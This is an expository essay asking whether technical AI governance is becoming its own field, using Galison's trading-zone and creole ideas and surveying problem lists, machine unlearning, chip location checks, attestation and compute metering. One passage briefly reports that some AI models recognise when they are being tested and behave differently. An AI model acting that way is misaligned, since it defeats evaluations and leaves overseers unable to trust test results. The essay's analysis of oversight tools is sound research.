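# Technical AI governance as an emerging creole field

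## What a creole field is, and what technical AI governance does

Technical AI governance is technical work in support of rules for artificial intelligence. Its practitioners measure what AI systems can do, look for ways to check what a data centre is computing, and design controls that could sit inside AI chips. Their work is meant to help governments, companies and auditors decide what to allow and check whether the rules are followed. It draws on machine learning, cryptography, hardware engineering, statistics, law and policy, and it is an open question whether it has become its own discipline.

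Suppose two governments sign a treaty that caps the size of the AI systems either may build. Someone has to design a test of whether each side is complying. The designer needs to know how AI systems learn, what a chip can record about its own activity, and what evidence a treaty inspector could accept. This person could be seen as a machine learning researcher on loan to policy or as a member of a new profession. When a researcher on loan leaves, the skill is lost to the job, and the successor has to start over from a parent discipline, an older field that supplies the people and the methods. A profession can train newcomers who have never worked in another field.

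### Trade without agreement

The historian of science Peter Galison developed a vocabulary for such cases while studying twentieth-century physics, and he presents it in *Trading Zone*, an excerpt from his 1997 book *Image and Logic*. Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders had separate journals and meetings, and they often disagreed about which entities exist and what counts as evidence that they do. They still built radar sets and accelerators together. According to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's account, they should have talked past one another, because Kuhn had used these same differences to identify communities with incommensurable beliefs.

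Galison's explanation was that they traded. A trading zone is a place or practice where groups with different methods and meanings coordinate work without full agreement. *Trading with the Enemy* (Galison, 2010) gives a minimal example, in which one person trades a salt shaker for another person's statuette. The statuette may be a religious object to one of them and an ornament to the other. They only have to agree that the two things can be exchanged.

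His example from physics is the mass of the electron in the years around 1905. Max Abraham took the electron for a rigid sphere whose mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Hendrik Lorentz thought it flattened as it moved through the ether. Albert Einstein dropped the attempt to derive mass from electromagnetism. Two experimenters, Kaufmann and Bucherer, were measuring the mass by bending the paths of fast electrons with electric and magnetic fields, and all the theorists accepted that the measurements bore on their theories. Lorentz conceded that Kaufmann's results contradicted his hypothesis. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment well, but he analysed the data in detail and worked out predictions for the experimenters to check. None of them translated one theory into another, but they roughly agreed on what a photographic plate in Kaufmann's laboratory could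 settle, despite their different ideas of what mass was.

A test of treaty compliance could work the same way. An engineer might accept a chip's reading because of a proof about its cryptography, while a diplomat might accept it because the other side's delegation did.

### From foreigner talk to creole

Traders need a shared language, and Galison took the stages of contact language from linguistics. Foreigner talk is a simplified version of a group's own language that its members use with outsiders, with fewer words, a fixed word order and no subordinate clauses. A pidgin is a simplified contact language built from at least two languages for a limited purpose, and it is nobody's native language. A creole is a pidgin that has been extended until it can serve as a native language. Galison also applied these terms to practices, including ones that consist mostly of diagrams, calculations or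 equipment. In this sense, a pidgin is a simplified practice shared between disciplines, and a creole is a hybrid practice in which newcomers can train from the start.

His linguistic example is Police Motu, from what is now Papua New Guinea. The Motu people traded pots and sea products for game and bush products, and they spoke a simplified Motu with their partners. *More on simplified Motu* (Dutton, 1986) also argued that a simplified form of the language, first reported at the end of the nineteenth century, served as foreigner talk. Europeans, who arrived from the 1870s, and later Chinese, Pacific Islanders and Malay Indonesians learned this simplified version. The British then set up colonial rule with a police force whose members often did not speak Motu natively. The police adopted the simplified language because it was already in use, and they elaborated it because governing a colony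 required a larger vocabulary than trade. Their prisoners were often men of high standing, who took the language back to their villages and gave it prestige. In time people used it in radio programmes and everyday life, and some children of policemen grew up with it as their first language. Linguists dispute how directly the police language descended from the old trade language, so the example is more reliable as an illustration of the stages of development than as an account of the language's ancestry.

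Physicists use foreigner talk too. In the early 1960s the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell planned a single book on quantum field theory but ended up writing two, one for experimenters and one for theorists. The experimenters' volume starts from rules for calculating how particles scatter, by drawing a diagram and putting in a given factor for each line. The theorists' volume contains the proofs. The central symbol stands for the wave function of a single particle in the first volume and for a field of operators that create and destroy particles in the second. An experimenter could calculate correctly and still disagree with a theorist about what the symbols stood for. Galison read the experimenters' volume as an attempt at a stable pidgin.

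His example of a scientific creole came from the Radiation Laboratory, which opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in late 1940 to develop radar around a British device for producing microwaves. The first group worked in a single room arranged by the parts of a radar set, with physicists and engineers at neighbouring desks. An engineer who had recorded sound for Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer shared the corner for display screens with a physicist from Yale.

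Theorists came to the laboratory with mathematics that nobody there could use directly. Microwaves are about as long as ordinary electrical components, so the standard calculations for circuits failed. Julian Schwinger started from Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, and derived rules that engineers could apply. As the war went on, he adopted the engineers' habit of replacing a complicated component with an imaginary "equivalent circuit" that gives the same output for the same input, and ignoring everything else about the component. Neither theorists nor radio engineers had calculated this way before the war.

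Seminars at the laboratory turned the assembly and testing of circuits, along with a good deal of lore, into courses. After the war, students could grow up "in" microwave electronics with no attachment to field theory or traditional radio engineering, which is when Galison speaks of a creole. The work was useful well before then. By the end of the war, the laboratory employed 3,900 people and had delivered $25 million worth of equipment to the armed forces.

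The last step is not guaranteed. Some of the Korean-English pidgins of the early 1950s disappeared when the fighting stopped. "Neutronics", a hybrid that nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped would flourish after 1945, more or less died out. But a trading zone can also grow from almost nothing, and without a war to drive it. In 1990 string theorists and algebraic geometers shared only an interest in one number, the count of a certain kind of curve on a certain surface. The physicists had calculated 317,206,375 and the mathematicians 2,682,549,425. The mathematicians then found and corrected an error in their computer program, and got the physicists' figure. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed, and within a few years the two groups were debating whether to train people who could move between the two fields.

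Galison repeated a conjecture from linguistics that some pidgins last because contact among three or more languages keeps any one group from reabsorbing the pidgin into its own. The wartime laboratories fit this conjecture, since theorists, experimenters, instrument makers and two kinds of engineer had to work together there, but he called this application speculative. Biochemistry, another of his creoles, came from only two fields, so a third cannot be necessary, and the laboratories alone are weak evidence that a third helps.

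### Exchange that never merges

Groups can also cooperate for years without producing a creole. *Trading zones revisited* (Collins, Evans and Gorman, 2017) describes arrangements in which each side keeps its own way of working. Its examples come mainly from physicists who built detectors for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that merging stars send out.

The physicists wanted astronomers to point telescopes at the source of any candidate signal. They sent some of their own members to spend time among astronomers and learn how they think. These ambassadors could then predict for their colleagues how astronomers would react to a proposal. In December 2016, for instance, the physicists were told by email that the astronomers would prefer more alerts to fewer. Former astrophysicists who joined the gravitational wave group also brought referred expertise, which is skill learned in one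 field and used in another.

Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) argued in *Expertise revisited II* that technical skill transfers successfully to a new field only if its owner also becomes fluent in that field's language. This can take a long time. Harry Collins, a sociologist, once passed as a gravitational wave physicist in a blind question-and-answer test that excluded mathematics, but by the estimate in *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015), he had spent nearly a decade among the physicists to prepare. Useful fluency surely takes less time, but in a field that relies on referred expertise, every newcomer has to acquire it.

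A buyer who orders specified deliverables does not need a contractor who understands the wider project. A contractor who installs a seismometer of a given sensitivity at a given spot need not know that a gravitational wave detector stands nearby. But someone has to write the specification. Collins's research group hired a software firm to build a program for its experiments and expected the firm to adapt as it came to understand the work. The firm did what the contract specified and charged extra for anything else, so the group employed a programmer, who became part of the team. A government that orders a treaty test from a contractor would face the same difficulty if it could not say beforehand what the test had to show.

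A rotating exchange between older disciplines would consist of these arrangements. Cryptographers and machine learning researchers would arrive, learn enough policy language to be useful, finish a project and return to their own fields, and others would replace them. The work could be excellent, and the exchange could last a long time without anyone being native to it.

It is hard to say from the evidence in Collins and colleagues how long a hybrid field lasts, because their main example, gravitational wave physics, was itself changing. They called its ambassadors and referred experts temporary. Once the detectors had found gravitational waves, the field began to merge with astronomy and astrophysics, and they expected the trading zone to disappear. So a hybrid can also be absorbed into one of its parent fields instead of becoming a creole or remaining a lasting exchange.

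### What technical AI governance does

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. During training, the model runs on large amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, such as answers to users. Compute is the processing power used for training or inference, or the chips that supply it. Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting its floating-point arithmetic operations, or FLOP. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do.

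*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". "Technical" here refers to the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields. "AI governance" refers to the processes and structures through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI.

Watermarking is an example of this kind of gap. A watermark is a signal in AI-generated content that people cannot perceive but a detection program can. Policymakers in several countries took up the idea while it was still unclear whether existing methods could do what they wanted, or would keep working as AI improved. Finding out takes technical skill, and the answer affects what a sensible rule would require.

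Reuel and colleagues give the work three uses. It can identify where governance needs to step in, as when someone who follows progress in video generation warns early about convincing fakes. It can inform a choice between policies, such as making developers register or making them disclose, where the better option may depend on technical detail. It can also improve the options themselves. If outside auditors could robustly evaluate a model without seeing its inner workings, regulators could enforce safety requirements that they otherwise could not. Reuel and colleagues compare the work to the technology that supports financial regulation and supervision. They also warn that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance, and that a chip mechanism that makes large AI projects visible could help someone spy on ordinary users.

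AI safety research, by contrast, aims to make AI systems themselves safer. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety research, while working out how a regulator could confirm that the model refuses them, without trusting the company, is technical AI governance. The two fields overlap, because Reuel and colleagues include work on safety or robustness wherever it supports governance. They list models that resist malicious modification, for example, because such models would give policymakers another way to prevent misuse.

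Governance research in law, economics or political science deals with matters such as inequality, national power and who gets a say in decisions. Technical AI governance takes a goal from that research, such as accountability, and looks for the engineering problems involved in achieving it, like how to make an audit verifiable or trace where training data came from. Collins and colleagues distinguish the technical phase of a public decision, which produces knowledge about the world, from the political phase, which settles preferences and priorities. Estimating how often a treaty test would miss a violation belongs to the technical phase, but expertise in machine learning gives no special authority over the political question of how many misses the parties can tolerate.

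Technical AI governance is defined by its purpose, so the definition cannot settle whether the field is a creole. A cryptographer who proves a theorem for AI auditors to use has done technical AI governance, but may never want to be anything other than a cryptographer. Reuel and colleagues call the area a field, yet their catalogue of open problems comes with a guide for readers from seven technical backgrounds, from machine learning theory to hardware engineering. If the three-language conjecture is right, having that many parent disciplines should help keep the hybrid from falling back into one of them. But the range of backgrounds is also consistent with an exchange in which specialists contribute for a time and then return to their own disciplines.

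### Five tests

Collins and Evans complain that people use "trading zone" in a "lite" way, as if the phrase itself explained how groups with different languages communicate. Deciding whether a particular hybrid has become a creole requires specific evidence, and Galison offered no checklist. The five tests below are this reference's own, drawn from his account. They are based on the criteria he took from Kuhn for distinguishing scientific communities, and on what changed when radar work became a field that newcomers could be trained in.

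1. A creole field has problems of its own. It would count in favour if some problem stayed open after the cryptographer, the machine learning researcher and the lawyer had each solved their part to the satisfaction of their colleagues. If every problem comes apart into pieces that the parent disciplines can set and mark by themselves, that counts for an exchange. A published list of problems proves little either way, since it may be an invitation to visitors.

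2. It has methods of its own. Borrowing is no objection, because every creole starts with borrowed parts. What matters is whether practitioners have reworked the parts into something new to all the parents, as Schwinger's microwave circuits were new to theorists and engineers alike. Standard tools from security or statistics, applied to AI and judged by the usual standards of security or statistics, would count against.

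3. Its vocabulary does more than let people close a deal. Engineers and policymakers can use one word for years while each side explains it from its own dictionary, and that is a pidgin at best. Galison described full creoles as rich enough for poetry and for reflection on the language itself. The scientific counterpart would be practitioners who use the field's terms to reach conclusions that neither side could have stated before, and who argue in those terms about whether the terms are any good.

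4. It has its own venues, since separate journals, meetings and preprint networks were among Kuhn's marks of a community. The reviewers matter more than the name on the door. A venue counts in favour if people from the field decide there what good work is. It counts against if authors have to present the work as machine learning, or as law, to get it accepted.

5. Its practitioners trained in it first. Evidence in favour would be people whose first research training was in technical AI governance, under teachers who work in it, and who then found jobs there. A steady supply of converts from other fields, many of whom go back, would count for the exchange. This test should weigh most, because growing up in the practice is what separates a creole from a pidgin. It is also the slowest to give an answer. In 1945 microwave electronics and neutronics would probably both have failed it.

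## The list of problems the field set itself

People working on AI governance asked engineers for help several times before anyone drew up a full list of problems. In *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe divided the subject into the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance structures. Engineers and computer scientists would study the technical landscape, working out what AI systems might become able to do, how soon and how safely. Most of the agenda dealt with political matters such as lost jobs and races between AI developers.

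Two years later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) called for tools to check what AI developers say. AI companies had been publishing ethics principles, but outsiders had little means of checking whether the companies kept to them. The paper asked developers to make "verifiable claims", falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be likely or unlikely. It argued that people trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, laws and institutions that surround it, not because of its publicity about safety.

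The ten recommendations by Brundage and colleagues included specific jobs for technical people. Standards bodies should work with academia and industry on audit trails for safety-critical systems, so that investigators could trace the steps that led to an accident. Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips. At least one AI laboratory should estimate the computing power used in a single project in great detail, to find out whether others could do the same. Four of the ten concerned institutional measures, such as outside auditing and sharing incident reports. Brundage and colleagues regarded AI development as a sociotechnical system, which includes the relations between people and machines as well as the machines themselves. They also warned that verification alone would not be enough, since some important claims cannot be verified and governments would still have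 to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark added measurement to the list in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They proposed that governments themselves track the abilities and effects of AI systems, which would require technical people to supply the measurements.

By 2024 governments were writing rules that assumed such tools already existed. Lisa Soder's *Position Paper at ICML* summarises a survey of policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China, which Soder carried out with Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and Trond Arne Undheim for the International Conference on Machine Learning. The EU's AI Act and a US executive order both required developers to evaluate their models for certain dangers. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) For many of these dangers no evaluation existed,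 and where one did, it was uncertain how well it measured what it was supposed to. The four asked machine learning researchers to work on closing the gap. Reuel and Bucknall then led a much larger group, including Soder, that set out to list everything that was missing.

### Making the list

Reuel and colleagues began by searching Google Scholar and SSRN, a repository used mainly by social scientists, for titles and abstracts that combined "technical" with terms for AI and terms for governance or regulation. They found nothing. This probably means that no paper presented itself as being about the technical side of AI governance, rather than that no paper used these words together, since all of them are common in titles and abstracts. If so, the search is evidence that the field had no name, but not that nobody was doing the work, a good part of which Brundage and colleagues had described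 four years earlier.

The group had no literature to summarise, so it relied on experts. It searched again without the word "technical", compared what governance proposals needed with what existing tools could do, and drafted a set of problems. Five experts criticised the draft. The group then held interviews and focus groups with more than 30 researchers and practitioners, including its own members. Finally, it compared its categories with earlier catalogues of AI risks and governance problems, and found that every major challenge that could have a technical component fit into one of them. This is a weak check, because the categories are broad enough to hold almost anything technical. Reuel and colleagues concede that their taxonomy reflects the experts who made it, and that there is no ground truth to test it against.

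The list appeared in July 2024, and Reuel and colleagues published the journal version in 2025. It is a grid. The rows are "capacities", the things someone governing AI needs to be able to do, and the columns are "targets", the parts of an AI system to which a capacity applies. The table gives one example for each combination.

| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
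| Assessment | Trace a model's behaviour to its training data | Tell AI training from other computing jobs | Make evaluations reliable | Measure effects on users and society |
| Access | Let outsiders study a dataset without breaching privacy | Provide computing power to researchers | Let auditors examine a model | Let researchers study records of use |
| Verification | Confirm which data trained a model | Confirm where a chip is | Confirm claims about a model's properties | Confirm that the audited model is the one in use |
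| Security | Stop users from extracting training data | Make chips resist tampering | Prevent theft of the weights | Detect attacks on a running model |

Two more capacities span all four columns. Operationalisation turns principles and legal requirements into technical procedures and standards, and ecosystem monitoring tracks risks, trends, environmental effects and supply chains. The grid has 38 problem areas, which Reuel and colleagues illustrate with 101 example questions.

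Verification has 24 of the questions and security has 23, while operationalisation has only three. One of the three is which properties of an AI system indicate risk reliably enough for a regulator to target. Regulators have used the amount of training compute, but a small model with well-chosen training can outperform a larger one, and it is unclear which of the many computations behind a modern system should count towards the total. Answering this question takes knowledge of both regulation and machine learning. If the field has problems of its own, operationalisation is a natural place to look for them, but it has the fewest questions on the list.

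The 33 authors came from universities such as Stanford, Oxford and MIT, policy institutes in Washington and Berlin, non-profit research groups, and a few companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. None listed a government body or a chip manufacturer as an affiliation, so the group left out the inspectors who would have to accept the evidence and the manufacturers who would have to build much of the hardware. Only Reuel and Bucknall endorsed the whole paper. The others may have disagreed with parts of it, much as Galison's traders cooperated without agreeing on everything.

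### A guide for visitors

The paper's guide for readers lists seven backgrounds: machine learning theory, applied machine learning, cybersecurity, cryptography, hardware engineering, software engineering, and mathematics and statistics. It has no entry for readers trained in technical AI governance. This does not count for much against the field, since the guide was meant to recruit people and hardly anyone could have had that training in 2024. But it does mean that the work was expected to come from people trained in other fields.

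The way the list matches problems to backgrounds is more informative. It assigns 24 of the 38 areas to machine learning theorists and 17 to cryptographers. Ten areas appear under a single background, which suggests that one parent discipline could handle them alone. Another 25 appear under two or more, including confirming what a data centre has been computing, which appears under five. These overlaps may reflect hybrid problems, but they don't prove it, since two backgrounds may share an area because the work needs both or because either could do it.

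Three areas are not listed under any background: evaluating AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision; verifying systems that keep changing; and mapping supply chains. The omission may be an oversight, but changing systems are still a good candidate for a native problem. A commercial AI product consists of several models and filters, and its maker may update them more often than an auditor can inspect them. Reuel and colleagues suggest a registry that tracks the versions, but they do not know what it should record or how anyone would verify the entries. Settling that would require deciding how large a change has to be before an old audit stops counting. That decision needs both a software engineer, who can measure the change, and a lawyer, who can say what the audit was for.

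### An inherited problem and a new one

Machine unlearning means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. For governance, it offers a remedy when a company has already trained a model on private, copyrighted or dangerous material. Retraining from scratch without the material would also work, but it is expensive.

Machine learning researchers were working on unlearning before Reuel and colleagues published their list, and they would ask its questions about unlearning anyway. An unlearning method can leave the unwanted knowledge recoverable or damage related knowledge that should be kept. Knowledge removed in English may still be accessible in another language. Researchers can test for these problems with experiments on models and judge the results by their usual standards.

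Reuel and colleagues pair unlearning with "disgorgement", a legal term for giving up the gains from wrongdoing. If a court orders a company to remove the influence of stolen data from a model, the judge needs to know how much remaining influence is compatible with the order and what evidence would show that the company has complied. Those are governance questions. As listed, though, unlearning is a machine learning problem with a governance use, because the questions about evaluating it cover only whether the target is gone, whether other abilities survive and whether there are side effects.

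The need to verify chip location, by contrast, exists mainly because of rules. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smugglers get around the restrictions easily, and the authorities cannot tell where a chip is once it has left the country. Reuel and colleagues also mention cloud customers who want to confirm that their data stays within a legal jurisdiction. A data centre chip could prove its location by, for example, answering trusted servers fast enough to show that it is nearby.

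The proposed methods are all borrowed from other fields. One, a computing puzzle that only a large group of chips in one place could finish in time, builds on cryptographic work from 1999. The reader guide assigns the problem to cryptographers and hardware engineers. A cryptographer can show that a false answer is hard to produce, and an engineer can show that a chip's identity is hard to copy. Colleagues in each field can judge these results even if they have no interest in export controls.

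An export agency would still need a scheme for telling whether a chip that stops answering has been smuggled, has failed or is switched off. The scheme would have to be right often enough to be worth enforcing, and its design would depend on how chips fail, how smugglers adapt and what the law lets an inspector do next. That problem doesn't already belong to any parent discipline, so chip location does better than unlearning on the test of native problems. But the list's two questions about location are how to verify it and how to resist faked satellite signals, and specialists can work on both within their own disciplines.

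### What later lists kept

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) followed with a narrower list, sorting research topics by how dangerous it would be for countries such as the United States and China to work on them together. Joint work might advance harmful AI abilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or let the other side plant a hidden flaw in shared equipment. Bucknall and colleagues judged that verification mechanisms and shared protocols might suit cooperation particularly well. The United States and the Soviet Union had set a precedent with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which they worked together on methods for checking nuclear agreements.

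This way of ranking is more distinctive than the topics. A machine learning researcher would normally rank problems by scientific interest or usefulness, and a diplomat could not say which ones could reveal dangerous knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues needed both technical and diplomatic judgement for each topic. However, they considered technical AI governance together with technical AI safety rather than as a separate subject.

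The larger comparison is with *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which came out of a meeting that Singapore hosted in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. It updates a 2025 edition and cites the 2024 list, but is not a revision of that list. It also has a different scope, focusing on work that makes AI systems safer and leaving out policy research. Its four headings are risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience.

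Much of the 2024 list remains under these headings, including reliable evaluations, effects on society, labelling of AI-generated content and incident reporting. Outside access to models is now covered in a section on secure infrastructure for evaluation. Ideally, this infrastructure would prevent evaluators from seeing a model's weights and developers from seeing which tests the evaluators ran.

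Chip location no longer has its own entry. It is covered with other hardware problems in a short passage on mechanisms that could report who is running what, where and how much. Unlearning now appears in two places, under limiting what a model can do and under open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. For open-weight models, the difficulty is keeping removed knowledge from coming back. According to Casper and Mindermann, the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of further training by someone trying to restore it. In one experiment they cite, filtering text about biological hazards out of the original training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning as methods applied afterwards did. The list now covers unlearning in more detail as a machine learning problem, but still doesn't address the problem a court would face.

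In 2024, one of the 38 areas covered AI agents. There are now sections on designing agents safely, on interactions between agents, and on the infrastructure for identifying them, and a companion report sets out ten principles for managing their risks. Environmental effects and researchers' access to computing power had areas in the earlier grid but no longer appear in the section headings.

One new problem is that some models can now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which makes test results harder to trust. Another is that developers use their most capable models internally before anyone outside has seen them, including to develop new models and oversee other AI systems. Casper and Mindermann call the management of these internal uses "a challenging technical governance problem". This is difficult partly because even basic measures do not exist yet, such as how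 research effort divides between people and AI, or whether automated safety work is keeping pace with automated capabilities work. The problem comes from the need for outside oversight and does not obviously belong to any older field.

Six of the 33 authors from 2024 took part in the 2026 report. Stephen Casper was one of three lead writers, and Yoshua Bengio sat on the steering committee. Bucknall, Soder, Alan Chan and Sara Hooker contributed, but Reuel did not. Bengio and Hooker had also helped write the 2020 report on verifiable claims. Most of the other contributors were new, and they added groups missing from the 2024 list, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei, and the government safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea.

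The few people who appear on several lists could be the core of a new field or regular participants in an exchange between existing fields. The change of headings is better evidence, because in two years the governance problems moved from a list of their own to a list of safety research, alongside methods for training better-behaved models. That looks like the start of absorption into a neighbouring field, although a consensus about safety would group the problems under safety whether or not the field was being absorbed.

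### Political questions as engineering questions

Critics of this kind of work call it techno-solutionism, which Reuel and colleagues describe as relying solely on technical fixes for complex social problems that often involve value judgments. Such fixes can escape democratic oversight and create new problems.

The entry on chip location illustrates the objection. Someone can work on it without asking whether the United States should restrict chip exports, who loses from the restrictions, or who should be able to track a chip after its sale. Reuel and colleagues say they take no position on whether the proposals behind the problems they list are desirable. A critic can answer that a policy becomes more attractive once engineers have made it feasible, so choosing what to make feasible favours some policies over others.

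The sociotechnical alternative treats "society and technology together as one coherent system", a phrase Reuel and colleagues quote from its proponents. A sociotechnical researcher would start with the people and institutions involved. To address chip smuggling, they might ask who profits, why customs checks fail, and whether inspectors could visit data centres and count the chips. Reuel and colleagues do mention physical inspection as a non-technical option that others have proposed.

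Reuel and colleagues addressed the objection from the beginning. In a July 2024 talk previewing the paper, Bucknall described the field as "strictly in service of" sociotechnical, political and other solutions. In the paper, they add that some governance problems need mainly non-technical solutions, such as giving countries affected by AI a proper part in international decisions. They also note that their problems serve aims that can conflict. Wide access to a model helps outside researchers but may make the model less secure, and solving the technical problems of access and security would not settle how to balance the two.

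This is a good answer to the charge of relying solely on technology, but a weaker one to the worry about which problems get attention, which the 2026 report gives some support. Casper and Mindermann write that researchers had predicted some of the previous year's prominent incidents and known how to mitigate them for years, but market incentives had not been enough to prevent them. On AI-generated sexual images of children, they judge the science comparatively mature and say that the main constraint is getting companies to adopt standards and safeguards that are hard to remove. More research on detection would do little to increase adoption.

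The choice of columns in the grid had a similar effect. Reuel and colleagues considered making organisational processes a target but decided against it because the challenges there were mostly non-technical. Brundage and colleagues had put institutions first in 2020, arguing that people are ultimately responsible for AI development. Casper and Mindermann give organisations a section again, with the example of a company that discovers worrying behaviour in its own system and might either respond quickly or play the discovery down to protect other priorities. The evaluation could be equally good in both cases, so a grid that covers only data, compute, models and deployment would miss the difference.

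## Building governance functions into AI chips

Verifying a chip's location is one of several proposed ways to use AI hardware to help enforce rules about AI. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function that serves a policy goal and is built into a chip, its firmware (built-in software) or an attached device. It might show a regulator which country the chip is in, certify the software the chip runs, or stop the chip once it has done the amount of work its license allows.

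Chips are a convenient place for governance functions because developers need many thousands of them to train a leading model and only a few companies can manufacture them. If those companies build in a mechanism, every new chip will have it. Chips already in use are harder to reach because someone has to find them first. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), that would depend on self-reporting by owners, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

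In 2020 Brundage and colleagues already thought that hardware could support claims about privacy and security and show how an organisation uses its computing resources. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers developed the idea in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They called it "on-chip governance" and argued that commercial chips already had many of the necessary security features, but that these would have to withstand much more determined attackers. The next year Aidan O'Gara led a group from AI policy and hardware security that described four kinds of mechanism in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. These included location checks and trustworthy measurements of a workload, the job a chip or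 data centre is running.

### Timing a chip's reply

Suppose an American company sells AI chips to a data centre in Singapore under an export licence that forbids moving them to China. During manufacture, each chip receives a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. The maker keeps the matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to forge one. Later, a trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server stops the clock and checks the signature.

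The message covers the distance between server and chip twice. If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the distance is at most *v* × *t* / 2. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km from the server.

This is a maximum because cable detours, delays in network equipment and the time the chip needs to sign all add time to the trip. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the calculated limit, so a chip in the same building as the server could appear to be up to 1,000 km away if the network was slow. A cautious regulator would also allow for radio links, which are faster than fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, the limit rises to 1,500 km.

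The check therefore places the chip inside a circle around the server, and how useful the circle is depends on geography. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the 10-millisecond reply rules it out even on the cautious assumption, but Kuala Lumpur and much of Sumatra remain possible. With a server in Seoul, the same reply would not even rule out Beijing, which is only about 950 km away. Several servers can narrow the area, because the chip has to be inside all their circles. According to TechSpot, Fist, by then a former engineer working on policy, expected the method to identify which country a chip was in.

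The reply proves only where the private key is. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats protecting the key as the main security issue. The regulator also has to trust the people who run the server, the manufacturer's record of which key belongs to which chip, and the exporter's record of who bought each chip.

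Cryptographers have worked on this kind of timing since at least 1993, when Stefan Brands and David Chaum published *Distance-Bounding Protocols*. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund both say it has been shown to work on the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Both were arguing for a law on chip tracking, but the claim is plausible because the protocol is simple. A demonstration does not show how often honest data centres would fail the check if hundreds of thousands of chips had to answer over ordinary networks.

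### Attesting to hardware and software

A location check does not show what software a chip is running. For that, engineers use remote attestation, in which a device sends a distant party cryptographic proof of its hardware and the software it is running.

Nvidia includes attestation in Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that it offers free to owners of its data-centre chips. According to Nvidia's introduction to the product, a small program on the customer's server requests measurements of the chip's current state. The chip signs them using a certificate that traces back to Nvidia, and the program sends them to an Nvidia service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand.

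Passing attestation shows that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product with approved, unmodified firmware. It does not show what the customer has been computing. Whether attestation can robustly establish what data a chip is processing is an open question, according to Reuel and colleagues.

Confidential computing might help with this. A program runs in a protected part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, where even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter it. Companies use this to process sensitive data on rented computers. For governance, the protected program could measure how a chip is used. A regulator and a developer would agree on the program's code, attestation would confirm that the chip had run it, and the regulator would receive only the result. O'Gara's group says the result might include the size of a workload and the hours of operation. The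 developer could prove these facts without revealing its model.

Everyone involved would still have to trust Nvidia. It designs the chip, anchors the certificates, sets the reference values and runs the service that compares them. Nvidia publishes the code of the program that runs on the customer's server, so outsiders can see what the program collects, but they cannot check the chip itself that way. A cloud customer who wants to know whether a chip has the right firmware may find this acceptable. A foreign government or an agency investigating Nvidia has less reason to accept it.

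Attestation is in commercial use, but Fleet Intelligence supports it only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips and can only monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Protected meters for regulators are still a proposal. Reuel and colleagues also ask how to reduce the extra computation that verification requires, since it could make verification impractical across a large cluster of chips.

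### Metering and limiting use

Under a usage limit, the chip's owner would obtain a digitally signed licence for a set amount of computation. The chip would check the signature, count operations as it ran, and slow down or stop when it reached the limit. The owner would then need a new licence, which the licensing authority might grant only after receiving a report on the work so far.

Some of the necessary parts already exist in the H100, which has counters for FLOP, memory accesses, power consumption and traffic between chips. Designers could adapt these counters by adding logic that takes its maximum values from a licence, according to an analysis by RAND, an American research organisation, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

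Counting the operations on a single chip would reveal little about a large project, however. Suppose a government requires a licence for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format usual for training. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of that rate would reach the threshold after about 290 days, and each chip's counter would read about 10²². A chip used over the same period to answer users' questions could show a similar figure. To recognise the training run, the regulator would have to know which chips had worked together and add up their counts without counting any work twice.

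James Petrie and colleagues designed the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, partly for this purpose. It adds a "guarantee processor" that monitors all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. Both sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Payment terminals have long used a version of this protection, erasing their keys if someone opens them.

The regulator would have to trust the people who designed the guarantee processor and built the enclosure, rather than the owner's honesty. The owner would have to trust them too, along with whoever issues the licences, because a refusal to renew a licence could shut down a data centre.

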